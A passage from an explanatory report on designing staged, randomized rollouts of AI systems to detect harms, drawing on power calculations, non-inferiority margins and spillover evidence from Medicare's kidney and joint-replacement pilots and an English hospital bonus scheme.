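The evaluators also made these calculations for the transplant waiting list, transplants and their surveys. They could detect a difference of 3 percentage points in the share of home patients who gave their dialysis staff a top rating, and about 1.5 points on quality-of-life scales whose standard deviation is 10. They concluded that the pilot was "sufficiently powered to detect important differences in key outcomes". But they published no such figure for deaths, infections or hospital stays, the outcomes most likely to reveal harm if, for example, clinics had pushed frail patients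 into home treatment to earn a bonus.

A planned minimum detectable effect is a forecast that can be checked after the study using the width of the confidence interval. Multiplying half the width of a 90% interval by 1.51, or of a 95% interval by 1.43, gives the study's actual minimum detectable effect. Ji, Einav and colleagues (2022) studied the first year independently in *Financial Incentives to Facilities and Clinicians Treating Patients With End-stage Kidney Disease*, so the table also includes their plan. They used 95% intervals and a 5% significance level, while Negrusa and colleagues used 90% and 10%.

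| Outcome | Planned minimum detectable effect | Estimate and interval | Minimum detectable effect achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on home dialysis, 2021–2023 (Negrusa) | 1.9 points | −0.07 (−0.49 to 0.35) | 0.6 points |
| Patients on transplant waiting list, 2021–2023 (Negrusa) | 1.9 points | 0.81 (−0.14 to 1.8) | 1.5 points |
| Transplants per 1,000 patient-months, 2021–2023 (Negrusa) | 0.30 | 0.35 (0.06 to 0.64) | 0.44 |
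| New patients trying home dialysis within 90 days, 2021 (Ji) | 1.98 points | 0.12 (−1.42 to 1.65) | 2.2 points |

The evaluation was three times as precise as planned for home dialysis, probably because a region's past use of home dialysis predicts its later use very well. Difference-in-differences uses this relationship, but the design effect formula alone does not. Transplants are rare, so a region's past record predicts its later transplants less well, and the evaluation was less precise than planned for that outcome.

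Ji and colleagues had less precision because they followed only 18,621 people, all aged 66 or over and new to dialysis. They chose new patients because a payment rule seemed more likely to affect a first choice of treatment than to make people switch. They judged in advance that an effect of about 2 points was plausible because CMS's actuaries had forecast annual growth of about that size. They did not analyze deaths or hospital stays because they lacked the power to detect meaningful changes. That is more useful than a table of insignificant results, which readers could easily take for good news.

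Two other studies found some evidence of an effect on new patients. *Association of the End-Stage Renal Disease Treatment Choices Payment Model* (Johansen, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that home dialysis grew faster among new patients in the pilot regions over the first 18 months. *Pay-for-Performance Incentives for Home Dialysis Use and Kidney Transplant* (Koukounas, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found no effect among all patients over two years (−0.20 points, with a 95% interval from −0.73 to 0.33). Among new patients alone, it found an increase of 1.1 points before adjustment, just large enough to be significant. That increase is well within Ji's interval, which extends up to 1.65, so the pilot may have had a small effect on new patients that one team detected and another, with less data, could not.

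Even if it did, the effect on all patients was close to zero after four years. The final results can add only one more year because CMS ended the pilot early, on December 31, 2025 (California Hospital Association, *HPA Summary CY 2026 ESRD PPS Final Rule*, 2025).

Negrusa and colleagues did report faster growth in home dialysis among rural patients, the group for which they had the least power. The result is plausible because rural patients have the longest journeys to a clinic, but its direction is more reliable than its size. Studies with low power tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only unusually large estimates count as significant. If the planned precision for rural patients was right, an estimate had to exceed about 4.5 points to be significant, whatever the true effect was.

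### A rise in transplants that nobody can explain

The clearest change in the kidney pilot was in transplants, which rose by 0.35 per 1,000 patient-months more in the pilot regions than elsewhere. This was an increase of 9%, or about 550 extra transplants over three years. Nearly all of the increase came from deceased donors, which CMS had not directly rewarded. The pilot rewarded clinics for transplants from living donors and for getting patients onto the waiting list, and neither of these changed significantly.

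Negrusa and colleagues could not identify a mechanism for the extra transplants. They suggest that the organizations that collect organs, or the transplant centers, may have happened to improve more in the pilot regions for reasons unrelated to the payments. They nevertheless conclude that the pilot increased transplants. Koukounas and colleagues estimated a smaller rise over the first two years, equivalent to 0.2 per 1,000 patient-months, which was not significant (95% interval −0.1 to 0.4).

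With 46 outcomes and a 10% significance level, chance alone would make four or five look significant, as in the placebo tests. Six outcomes were significant over the full three years: home dialysis training, restarts of home dialysis after a failed transplant, departures from home dialysis because of a transplant, deceased-donor transplants, all transplants, and a minor category of spending. Three of these largely count the same event in different ways. The transplant result might still be real, but it would be weak evidence for expanding the pilot.

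If the outcomes are independent, a developer who tests for 20 harms at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even when the system is harmless (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests would then use a 0.25% level, and the multiplier in the formula for the minimum detectable effect would rise from 2.8 to about 3.9. The developer would get fewer false alarms but miss more real harms, which is a bad trade-off if the harms are serious.

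It is better to name two or three main harms in advance, design the rollout to detect those, and check any unexpected change in another outcome with new data. The designers of the malaria vaccine pilot did this with their three safety signals. In a rollout, the new data can come from the next group of areas. If self-harm rises unexpectedly in the first stage, the developer can make it a main outcome of the second, at a size fixed beforehand.

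The developer should also publish every outcome it tested, including those that showed nothing, because readers can't judge one striking result without knowing how many outcomes it tested. Researchers don't always adjust their intervals for the number of outcomes. *Dialysis Facility Performance after Health Equity Scoring Incentives*, by Koukounas, Dixit and colleagues, studies the pilot's extra credit for clinics with many low-income patients. It notes that its intervals are unadjusted and can't replace hypothesis tests.

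### No harm found, or harm ruled out?

Negrusa and colleagues found no significant change in any measure of care quality. That could be because the pilot was harmless or because the study was too small to detect the harm. The upper end of the confidence interval is more informative because it is the largest increase in harm reasonably compatible with the data. The table gives this upper limit for four outcomes.

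| Share of patients affected each month | Before the pilot | Estimated change in points (90% interval) | Upper end as a relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hospital stay | 10.1% | 0.01 (−0.14 to 0.16) | 1.6% |
| Abdominal infection, among patients who dialyze through the abdomen | 4.3% | −0.10 (−0.35 to 0.15) | 3.5% |
| Hospital stay for a non-infectious problem where the dialysis machine connects to a blood vessel | 0.79% | −0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03) | 4% |
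| Infected blood vessel, among patients whose blood passes through a machine | 0.97% | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 8% |

All four results are "not significant", but some are more reassuring than others. The evaluators could rule out an increase of more than about 2% in hospital stays, but not an 8% increase in blood-vessel infections, which would mean about 40 more infected patients every month in the pilot regions.

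Between 2017 and 2023, the death rate in the pilot regions rose by nearly a quarter, from 13.7 to 17.0 per 100 patients a year. It rose almost as much in the other regions, from 14.1 to 17.3, in a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic. Koukounas and colleagues estimated that the pilot changed the share of patients who died within three months by −0.04 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.05. The upper end is equivalent to about 140 extra deaths a year among the roughly 71,000 patients they followed in the pilot regions, an increase of between 1% and 2%. The most likely effect is close to zero, and the result is strong evidence against a large harm, but it does not rule out a harm of that size.

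To turn an upper limit into a decision, someone has to say how much extra harm would be too much. Medical researchers call this figure a non-inferiority margin. They fix it before the trial, and they call the new treatment "non-inferior" only if the whole confidence interval lies below it. With a margin of 5%, the kidney pilot would pass on hospital stays, abdominal infections and blood-vessel problems, but not on blood-vessel infections. (This is only an illustration. Anyone who chooses a margin after seeing the results can choose one that gives the answer they want.)

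A non-inferiority test requires the developer to show that any harm is smaller than the margin. With an ordinary test, a developer who runs a small, noisy study will probably find no significant harm and go ahead. The same study produces a wide confidence interval that extends past the non-inferiority margin, so the developer can't go ahead on that evidence and has a reason to run a bigger study. A non-inferiority test also fits the Innovation Center's task of finding savings that don't make care worse, but the kidney evaluation tested each quality measure only for a difference from zero.

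A result can be both significant and non-inferior. If a system raises fraud by 2%, with an interval from 1% to 3%, and the margin is 5%, the harm is real but smaller than the maximum the developer said it would accept. Whether to accept it depends on the system's benefits, who gets them, and who bears the harm. The developer should not decide this alone, since the victims of fraud may never have used the system.

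Margins have two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, developers update their systems often, and small harms accumulate. If each of ten updates raises a harm by 2% over the previous version, each could pass with a 5% margin, but together they would raise it by 22% (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). A holdout that keeps the original version would reveal the total. Second, although a margin protects against noise, it doesn't protect against dilution. If half the people in the treated areas never use the system, or people in the comparison areas use a rival's product, the measured difference shrinks toward zero and a harmful system may pass. Careless record-keeping can have the same effect.

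### The calculation for an AI rollout

The simplest case is a lottery among individual users. Take the earlier example of a chatbot with 500 million weekly users and 50,000 mental-health crises a week, which an update raises by 2%. Suppose the developer keeps a random 1% of users on the old version and can count crises in both groups from hospital records. Those five million people would have about 500 crises a week, and that count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about √500, or 22, which is 4.5%. The much larger group on the new version adds almost no noise.

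2.8 × √(1/500 + 1/49,500) ≈ 12.6%

After one week, the developer could expect to detect only an increase of about 13%. Detecting the 2% increase would take about 40 weeks. It would take between four and five weeks with 10% of users on the old version, and less than two with an even split. A 1% holdout is therefore a reasonable choice for detecting a large harm quickly or a small one over many months, but it would have provided little evidence over a single weekend.

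Now suppose that the system's victims are often not its users, so the developer assigns whole areas. It measures the percentage change in fraud complaints in each area from the year before the rollout to the year after. Even without the system, some areas would go up and others down. Let these changes have a standard deviation of 10% between areas. With 50 treated areas and 50 comparison areas:

standard error = 10% × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2%

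minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × 2% = 5.6%

If each area normally has 1,000 complaints a year, the rollout could cause 56 more in each treated area, or 2,800 in all, and there would still be a one-in-five chance of not detecting the increase. The chance of detection is about 52% for a true increase of 4%, and 17% for one of 2%. In a country that loses $10 billion a year to fraud, a 2% increase would add $200 million a year in losses and would usually go undetected in this rollout.

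| Treated areas | Comparison areas | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | 12.2% |
| 10 | 90 | 9.3% |
| 25 | 25 | 7.9% |
| 50 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 200 | 200 | 2.8% |

Halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many areas. The minimum also depends on how the areas are split. With 50 areas in total, an even split can detect an increase of 7.9%, but 6 treated areas and 44 comparison areas can detect only about 12%. Even with an unlimited number of comparison areas, the minimum for six treated areas would be 11.4%. A cautious developer may have good reason to start with six areas, to limit the number of people exposed, but the first stage can then reveal only large harms. The developer shouldn't cite its failure to find a smaller harm as grounds for a much wider release.

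The 10% combines real differences between areas, such as a local fraud gang or a police campaign, with the randomness of counting, which matters more when the numbers are small. For an area with 1,000 complaints in each year, counting contributes a standard deviation of about 4.5% (√(2/1,000)), so most of the 10% comes from real differences. For a rarer harm with 50 cases per area in each year, counting alone contributes 20%. If the real differences stay the same, the minimum detectable effect when comparing 50 areas with 50 others rises to about 12%. Larger areas or longer stages would make smaller effects detectable for the rare harm but would do little for the common one.

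### What baseline data and matching add

These figures assume good data from before the rollout. Without them, the developer would have to compare levels of fraud instead of changes, and levels usually vary much more between areas. If their standard deviation is 30%, the minimum detectable effect with 50 areas in each group is 16.8% instead of 5.6%. Without a year of earlier records, the developer would need nine times as many areas to detect the same 5.6% effect.

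The gain depends on how well the past predicts the future. If *r* is the correlation between an area's level before and after, and levels vary equally in both years, then:

standard deviation of changes = standard deviation of levels × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

Getting from 30% to 10% requires an *r* of about 0.94. If *r* is below 0.5, subtracting the earlier level makes the estimate worse, because it adds more noise than it removes. Analysts can avoid this problem by including the earlier level in a regression, which weights it by how well it predicts the later level. Ji and colleagues did this with each region's home dialysis rate from 2018, the year before CMS announced the pilot.

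The developer can reduce the noise further by pairing areas where fraud is likely to change in similar ways, for example two port cities with the same main industries, and drawing lots within each pair. If the pairing accounts for half of the variance in changes, the standard deviation falls from 10% to about 7%, and the minimum detectable effect with 50 areas in each group falls from 5.6% to 4%. Doubling the number of areas would give the same improvement. Pairing requires some analysis beforehand, and pairing by population or average income achieves little if those don't predict how fraud changes.

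The best way to get the 10% figure is from old records. The developer can take several past years in which nobody introduced anything, randomly split the areas into two groups many times, and measure the difference between the groups each time. The standard deviation of those differences is the standard error to plan with. It includes any tendency of neighboring areas to rise and fall together, which the simple formula leaves out.

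### When only a few areas have the system

The 12% for six treated areas is optimistic. The multiplier of 2.8 is right only if the evaluators know how much areas vary, but they have to estimate this from the data. They can use the 44 comparison areas if they assume that the treated areas vary by the same amount. Otherwise, they can use only the six treated areas, and the extra uncertainty raises the minimum detectable effect to about 14%.

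The assumption is doubtful because the system may do more harm in some areas than in others. If its effect varies between areas with a standard deviation of 10%, on top of the ordinary variation of 10%, the minimum detectable effect is nearly 17%, even before allowing for the extra uncertainty.

With only six treated areas, an unrelated event in one of them can also decide the result. If a fraud wave raises complaints by 30% in one treated area, the average for the treated group rises by 5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points if 50 areas were treated. The usual formulas for the standard error tend to understate this risk when few areas have the system, so when the system has no effect, evaluators will report a significant one more often than the stated 5% of the time.

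Randomization inference is more trustworthy for small numbers, but it requires that the areas were chosen by lottery. The evaluators calculate what the result would have been under other possible draws if the system had no effect, and how often it would have been at least as extreme as the real one. There are almost 16 million ways to choose six areas from 50, which is plenty. But if the developer matched areas into three pairs and drew lots within each, there are only eight possible draws. Even the most extreme result would then occur by chance one time in eight, so no harm in the three treated areas, however large, could be significant at the 5% level.

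## When the rollout also affects the comparison group

Adding areas makes a comparison more precise, but that doesn't help if the system also changes outcomes in the comparison areas. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison group on the assumption that the system did not affect it. Evaluators call it a spillover when the system affects people who were not assigned it.

Suppose a new AI system causes 10 extra fraud complaints per 1,000 people in the areas that have it, and 4 per 1,000 in the comparison areas because scammers who use the system call people there too. Evaluators who compare the two groups would report an effect of 6 per 1,000, which understates the harm in the areas with the system and omits the harm in the comparison areas.

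The estimate of 6 is even further off as a forecast for general release. If half the country has the system and long-distance scams add 4 complaints everywhere, giving it to the whole country would probably raise that to 8. With the 6 from local use, the total would be 14.

Spillover can also make a harm look larger than it is. The table shows four cases, with invented numbers.

| What happens | Extra complaints in treated areas | Extra complaints in comparison areas | Evaluators report |
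|---|---|---|---|
| The harm stays where the system is | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Scammers also call the comparison areas | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Scammers leave the comparison areas to concentrate on the treated ones | 10 | −4 | 14 |
| Scammers call the whole country equally | 10 | 10 | 0 |

These are spillovers between areas. Spillover between people in the same area is a problem mainly when designers assign the system to individuals. If scammers in a town defraud users and non-users of the system at the same rate, comparing the two groups shows no difference. Comparing whole towns avoids this problem, because a town's total includes all its victims.

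Spillover can also occur through markets, even between people who never interact. Suppose design firms in treated areas use an AI agent to cut prices and win customers from firms in the comparison areas. If the treated areas gain 100 jobs and the comparison areas lose 100, evaluators comparing the two will report a gain of 200 jobs, although the country has gained none. After general release, every firm would have the agent and the advantage would disappear.

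### The patients CJR did not target

CMS assigned CJR, its joint-replacement pilot, to metropolitan areas by lottery. The pilot changed what hospitals earned from patients in traditional Medicare but not from those in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative. Many hospitals treat both groups. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) used the lottery to measure the pilot's effect on Medicare Advantage patients in *Randomized trial shows healthcare payment reform has equal-sized spillover effects*. J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized evaluations, describes the sample as 400,000 patients and 1,500 hospitals in its summary, *The Spillover Effects of a Nationwide Medicare Bundled Payment Reform*.

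In the first two years, CJR reduced the share of targeted patients who went on to a nursing or rehabilitation facility by 3.4 percentage points, or 10%. Among the privately insured patients, whom it did not target, the share fell by 3.3 points, or nearly 12%.

The researchers think that fixed costs are an important reason. To send more patients straight home, a hospital might have to hire staff to plan their recovery, make arrangements with home nurses and persuade surgeons to change their habits. Most of this costs the same however many patients benefit. Once a hospital has paid for it, sending a privately insured patient straight home too costs little extra, and keeping a separate routine for each insurer would be a nuisance.

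Consistent with this explanation, spillovers were larger at hospitals where CJR had a larger effect on the targeted patients, and at hospitals that treated more of them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the number of Medicare patients at each hospital was not randomly assigned, and hospitals with more of them may differ in other ways.

An evaluator without a lottery might well have chosen the privately insured patients as the comparison group. They were in the same hospitals, often with the same surgeons, and any local shock would have affected them too. But the estimated effect would have been almost nothing:

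3.4 − 3.3 = 0.1 points

Einav and colleagues could detect the spillover because the lottery had left 104 areas without CJR. In those areas, they could observe privately insured patients whose hospitals had no reason to change.

Another Medicare experiment had a similar result. CMS sent warning letters to doctors who prescribed unusually large amounts of quetiapine, an antipsychotic. According to J-PAL's *The Spillover Effects of Health Care Interventions in the United States* (2023), doctors who got a letter prescribed less of it to privately insured patients as well as to Medicare patients. Researchers found no change among those doctors' colleagues, though they might have missed a small one.

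Studies of CJR's spillovers using other data have reached different results. *The spillover effects of Medicare's comprehensive care for joint replacement (CJR) model* (Kim and Jacobson, 2025) examined about 313,000 hospital stays in California, where three metropolitan areas were in the pilot and 23 were not. The share of patients who went straight home rose by about 2 percentage points more in the pilot areas among traditional Medicare patients, 3 points among those in private Medicare plans, and 2 points among people under 65 without Medicare. Kim and Jacobson also cite a study that found large spillovers in Florida, and two that found none using insurance claims. They point out that the claims data, unlike state hospital records, cover only some of the patients.

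The California results are weaker than they first appear. The main analysis treated patients as independent, although only three areas had the pilot. When Kim and Jacobson accounted for this, the confidence intervals for all three groups extended to about zero. Trends among patients in private Medicare plans also differed between the two sets of areas before CJR began. The national lottery provides much better evidence, and California's main contribution is weak evidence that the spillover also reached younger patients.

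AI could produce the same kind of spillover inside an organization. If a company gives an AI agent to half its customer-service teams, the company may rewrite its procedures for all of them. Comparing the teams would then miss most of the effect, including any harm to customers, but comparing companies that use the agent with companies that don't would capture it.

### Deaths outside an English bonus scheme

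CJR's spillover does not appear to have been harmful, but an English hospital scheme may have harmed patients it did not target. In October 2008 all 24 eligible hospital trusts in North West England joined Advancing Quality, which paid bonuses for good care of patients who had heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia or certain planned operations. In the first year, the top quarter of trusts received 4% on top of their usual payments for these patients, and the next quarter received 2%.

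*Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives* (Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) studied 3.7 million emergency patients with one of 50 other conditions. It compared deaths within 30 days of admission in the North West and the rest of England, from a year before the scheme began to three years after.

The death rate fell from 6.5% to 6.2% in the North West and from 6.9% to 6.3% elsewhere. After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals, the researchers estimated that the scheme had raised the death rate among these untargeted patients by 0.221 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Part of this increase seemed to come from hospitals sending patients to different doctors and departments. Adjusting for this as well reduced the estimate to 0.070 points.

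The researchers then looked at how many of the targeted patients each doctor treated. For untargeted patients whose doctor had no contact with the scheme, either directly or through colleagues, deaths rose by an estimated 0.321 points (standard error 0.114). That is about one extra death per 300 patients, and it is statistically significant. The estimate fell by 0.008 points for each targeted patient that the doctor treated per quarter. A typical doctor in the region treated 33, which was enough to cancel most of the increase:

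0.321 − 33 × 0.008 ≈ 0.06 points

Britteon and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have shifted shared resources, such as equipment and treatment facilities, toward the patients whose care earned bonuses, while doctors who treated those patients may have learned better habits and used them with their other patients. Doctors with no targeted patients had no bonus-earning patients to favor, so the researchers attribute the extra deaths among these doctors' patients to decisions made higher up in the hospital.

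The evidence for extra deaths is far from conclusive. The North West was not chosen at random, and the researchers had only one year of earlier data to check for parallel trends, so something else that changed in the region could be responsible. The estimate also depends on how they measured a doctor's contact with the scheme. When they used the share of a doctor's patients who were targeted instead of the number, the estimate fell to 0.093 points and was no longer significant. It did hold up in several other checks.

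Even the possibility matters for designers, because an evaluation of heart and pneumonia patients alone would have missed any such deaths. Using other patients in the same hospitals as the comparison group would have been worse. If the scheme raised their death rate by 0.2 points, subtracting that rise would have added 0.2 points to its apparent benefit. With CJR, the same choice of comparison group would have hidden a real effect. A hospital that tests an AI system for diagnosing heart attacks should therefore count deaths among all its emergency patients and compare them with deaths at other hospitals.

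### Surgeons, overlapping pilots and private plans

Some surgeons operated in both CJR pilot areas and comparison areas. In *Practice-Style Spillovers from Bundled Payment Reform*, Zeng (2026) looked for signs that these surgeons brought their new habits to the comparison areas, using two pilot areas and ten comparison areas in New York State. In the comparison areas, the likelihood that Medicare patients would go home with nursing visits rose 11.4 percentage points more for patients of surgeons who also worked in a pilot area than for patients of doctors with no such connection.

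Zeng then removed the connected doctors' patients from the comparison group. CJR's estimated effect on the share of Medicare patients who went home with nursing visits grew from 5.7 to 6.8 percentage points, and the estimated drop in the share who went home without them grew from 4.3 to 7.8 points. The usual comparison had understated the two effects by 16% and 45%, so Zeng's summary figure of 40–50% is near the top of the range.

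All these numbers are uncertain because they come from conference slides about one state, and the surgeons who crossed boundaries had only 613 patients in the data from before the pilot. Only 4% of those patients had gone home with nursing visits, compared with 47% of the unconnected doctors' patients, so the two groups might have changed differently even without the pilot. Zeng's advice to map where professionals work before choosing comparison areas is still sensible, and CMS could have done it from billing records.

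In the compulsory kidney pilot, the main source of contamination was other pilots. The voluntary kidney pilot of 2022 covered a share of patients about 10 percentage points higher in the lottery regions than elsewhere. If it raised home dialysis by 2 points among its own patients, it would add about 0.2 points to the compulsory pilot's apparent effect unless the analysis adjusted for it. That is about half the margin of error that Negrusa and colleagues reported.

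An earlier voluntary pilot, which ran from October 2015 to March 2021, could have caused the opposite error. Before the compulsory pilot began, the voluntary pilot covered 20% of patients in the lottery regions and 12% elsewhere. If its benefits stopped when it ended, the lottery regions lost more than the others, and the compulsory pilot would look less effective than it was.

Evaluators can adjust for overlap, but adjustment is difficult if the pilots change each other's effects. *Executive Summary, Third Annual Evaluation Report* (Negrusa, Wiens and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the kidney pilots might reinforce one another. CMS could have measured this by randomly assigning regions to neither pilot, one or both, but then it could not have let clinicians in every region volunteer for the second pilot. Two AI developers, or a developer and a government that runs a safety campaign, could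 coordinate their rollouts in the same way.

Patients' move to private plans may also have left clinics with less to gain from the kidney pilot than CMS had intended, which could partly explain why the pilot had so little effect. The bonuses and penalties applied only to traditional Medicare patients. In the pilot regions, private plans' share of patients with kidney failure rose from 5.8% before the pilot to 24.0% during it, with a similar rise elsewhere. A clinic has to train nurses and set up a home dialysis program whether the bonus covers nearly all its Medicare patients or three-quarters of them.

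### How AI reaches the comparison areas

People who have to wait for an AI system can usually get a similar one from a rival company, whereas hospitals in CJR's comparison areas could not sign up for its payments. They can also use the new system by working remotely for a company that has it or by borrowing an account. Even people who use no AI may read articles the system wrote or run software that contains code it wrote.

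Rival products greatly reduce what a rollout can detect. With 50 treated and 50 comparison areas, the example rollout could detect a 5.6% difference in fraud. If everyone in the treated areas used AI and nobody in the comparison areas did, this would also be the smallest detectable effect of using AI. Now suppose 60% of people already use some AI product, and the new system raises that to 80% in the treated areas. If the existing users are unaffected, the whole difference has to come from the additional 20%:

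5.6% ÷ (0.80 − 0.60) = 28%

So the system would have to raise fraud by 28% among the added users for the rollout to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 5.6% effect among them would take 25 times as many areas, because the difference between areas would be only 1.1%, a fifth as large, and the number of areas needed grows with the inverse square of that difference.

| Use in comparison areas | Use in treated areas | Smallest detectable effect among added users, with 100 areas | Areas needed to detect a 5.6% effect among them |
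|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 5.6% | 100 |
| 20% | 80% | 9.3% | 280 |
| 40% | 80% | 14% | 625 |
| 60% | 80% | 28% | 2,500 |
| 70% | 80% | 56% | 10,000 |

CMS started its CJR lottery with 388 metropolitan areas, so a rollout that needs 2,500 units cannot use metropolitan areas as its units. Smaller units would be more numerous, but more spillover would cross their boundaries.

The added users may also differ from other AI users. People who start using AI only when a developer brings it to their town are probably less keen on it than those who found a rival product themselves, so an estimate based on them may be wrong for heavier users.

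The difference between the treated and comparison groups can also shrink over time. When Oregon held a lottery for public health insurance, adults who won and enrolled also signed up some of their children, who had been eligible all along. After three months, one extra child had enrolled for every nine of these adults, according to J-PAL. A year after the lottery, the difference was no longer significant, mainly because families who lost had enrolled their children too. Similarly, if a comparison town adopted a rival chatbot six months after the rollout, the measured harm would shrink even if the harm in the treated town had not.

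Researchers who run experiments with AI already have trouble keeping it out of their comparison groups. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about trials that measure how much AI improves people's performance, for example in biology or cybersecurity. One expert expected cheating to be a bigger problem than in drug trials, where patients usually can't get the drug outside the trial. The experts also worried about people passing on what they had learned from an AI system, especially in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces.

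Experts did not agree on what a comparison group should have access to. Some studies allow only an internet search, while others provide human experts or other software. As everyday tools gain AI features, the added effect of a new model becomes harder to detect. Each model may add little to the previous one, even though the total change since people had no AI is large.

The experts' remedies include monitoring participants, blocking websites, lending out restricted laptops and keeping the groups apart. Some offer an amnesty at the end so that participants can admit to using AI without penalty. These remedies can work in a short, small trial (the median study had 110 participants), but a developer can't lend restricted laptops to a whole town for a year. Paskov and colleagues note that longer and more realistic studies are more prone to spillover and contamination.

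Some researchers drop people who broke the rules, but this can bring back selection bias, because those who turned to AI may be the ones who found the task hardest.

### Remedies and their costs

**Larger units.** If scammers mostly call people in nearby towns, the developer can combine neighboring towns into regions and assign each region as a whole. Most victims will then live in the same region as the scammer. The loss of sensitivity depends on how closely neighboring towns' fraud rates move together. Combining 100 towns into 25 regions would double the minimum detectable effect, from 5.6% to 11.2%, if fraud rates within each region always rose and fell together. If their changes were unrelated, averaging them would remove enough noise to make up for the smaller number of units. Real regions will be somewhere in between, and the developer can use past records to estimate where.

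For effects on jobs, the natural unit is an area where most people both live and work. This keeps local competition for workers inside the unit, but not competition for customers who buy online.

**Buffer areas.** The developer can leave out comparison areas that border treated ones or share many workers or customers with them. Dropping 20 of 50 comparison areas would raise the minimum detectable effect only from 5.6% to about 6.5%. The larger risk is that the remaining areas may be remote and rural, and no longer resemble the treated ones. To avoid this, the developer can draw lots only among areas that are already far enough apart.

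Keeping nearby areas in the data can also help show whether harm is spreading. It probably is if harm rises more in comparison areas close to treated ones than in distant ones. When Britteon and colleagues left out the four regions next to the North West, the estimated rise in deaths for patients of unexposed doctors fell only from 0.321 to 0.294 points, so they found little sign that the scheme had affected neighboring regions. This method works only for effects that weaken with distance, which many online effects don't do.

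**Varying the treated share.** The developer can hold two lotteries instead of giving the system to everyone or no one in an area. The first sets the share of people in each area who will get it, and the second picks those people. The table gives invented results for fraud cases per 1,000 people.

| Share of people with the system | Cases among people without it | Cases among people with it |
|---|---|---|
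| 0% | 10 | – |
| 25% | 11 | 13 |
| 75% | 13 | 15 |

Within each area, people with the system suffer 2 more cases of fraud per 1,000 than neighbors without it. A developer who ran an ordinary trial in one town would report that figure. But people without the system also suffer more fraud as their neighbors get it, by 1 case per 1,000 for each 25-percentage-point increase in the share of people with the system. If that continued, general release would add 4 cases per 1,000 through spillover and 2 through people's own use, for a total of 6, three times the single-town figure.

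The last step extrapolates from 75% to 100%, and harm may not grow linearly. Scammers might run out of easy victims, or a fraud technique might spread quickly once enough people know it. The design also splits the areas into more groups. With 100 areas in three groups, the minimum detectable effect between any two groups is about 6.9%. The design also needs some areas where nobody has the system, which is difficult if rivals sell something similar.

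The developer can use the same idea to measure spillover between areas. It could release the system to a fifth of the towns in some states and four-fifths in others, then compare the untreated towns in the two groups of states. If fraud rises more in the untreated towns of the four-fifths states, the extra rise is an estimate of the spillover. The estimate will be imprecise because there are far fewer states than towns.

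The developer should survey people in both the rollout and comparison areas about all the AI products they use, including rivals' products. Without a survey, it can't tell whether a small difference in outcomes between the areas means that AI does little harm or that both groups were using AI. Surveys cost money, and people may not know which of their tools contain AI or may not want to admit to using it at work.

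These data also let the developer convert a difference between areas into an effect per added user, but the uncertainty grows by the same factor. Suppose fraud rises 1.2% more in the treated areas, with a standard error of 2%, and the share of people using the system is 20 percentage points higher there. If the system affects only the added users, the estimated effect among them is 6%, with a standard error of 10%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −14% to 26%, so the data are consistent with either a large harm or a large benefit.

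The easiest remedy may be to release the system while few people have anything like it. A developer with a new capability has a period, perhaps only months, before rivals catch up. In a randomized rollout during that period, the difference in use between the groups could be close to that in the first row of the table of use rates. A year later, it might be closer to that in the last row. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that companies' phased releases are an underused opportunity, since companies often can't supply everyone at once. To use this early period, the developer has to have the lottery, baseline data and surveys ready before the model is ready.

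### Effects that no regional comparison can recover

Some effects reach every area equally, so the difference between treated and comparison areas is zero, however many areas there are. If scammers in treated towns choose victims at random from the whole country, fraud could double nationally with no difference between the two groups. Flawed code that an AI system adds to a widely used software library would expose companies everywhere to attack. If AI lowers the price of translation on a national online market, translators in comparison areas lose as much income as those in treated ones. Varying the share of people treated in each area doesn't help either, because the spillover depends on how many people have the system nationally.

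Effects that depend on everyone having the system don't appear in a partial rollout. A few job applicants with an AI writing assistant may get more interviews, but if every applicant has one, employers may stop reading cover letters. Releasing a model may also push rival developers to release theirs sooner. That would affect the whole world, so no group of towns could serve as a comparison.

Comparing countries can help when an effect stays within national borders, as it might for translation into a language spoken in only one country. But there are few countries to compare, they differ in many ways, and developers rarely choose at random which ones get a system first. When an effect crosses borders, evaluators have to compare trends before and after the release, and they can't be sure what else changed at the same time.

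Some harms are easier to detect if the developer records where they start instead of where the victims live. If investigators can trace scam calls to the towns they came from, evaluators can again use a regional lottery and compare the number of scams that start in treated and comparison towns. Investigators trace only some scams, and criminals may hide their location or move to a town that has the system. But if investigators trace the same share of scams in both groups and few criminals move, the comparison can reveal a rise in fraud even when the victims are spread evenly across the country.

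## Deciding when to stop, pause or widen a rollout

A comparison between areas protects people only if its results can change the rollout. At the end of each stage, and sometimes partway through, somebody has to decide whether to give the system to more people, pause the rollout or withdraw the system. For the Medicare pilots, Congress wrote the criteria for these decisions into law before the first pilot began.

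### The tests in the law

The tests are in section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which created the Innovation Center. In the U.S. Code, *Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation* requires the health secretary to end or change a pilot once testing has begun, unless the secretary expects it to improve care without raising spending, cut spending without making care worse, or improve care and cut spending. CMS's Chief Actuary, who heads the office that forecasts Medicare's costs, must certify the spending part. The secretary can end a pilot at any time.

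To expand a pilot, the secretary must expect the expansion to meet the same kind of test and find that it would not deny or limit anyone's benefits. The Chief Actuary must also certify that it would not increase net spending. Officials in the actuary's office told GAO that they certify an expansion if they consider it 90 to 95% likely to save money.

An expansion therefore needs both the secretary and the Chief Actuary to agree. They work for the same department, so the check is internal, but it prevents a secretary who likes a pilot from expanding it alone.

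Courts can't review CMS's decisions to end, change or expand a pilot, so CMS can act without years of lawsuits from clinics that stand to lose money. But if it ends a pilot for a bad reason, the only remedies are political.

### How the kidney pilot ended

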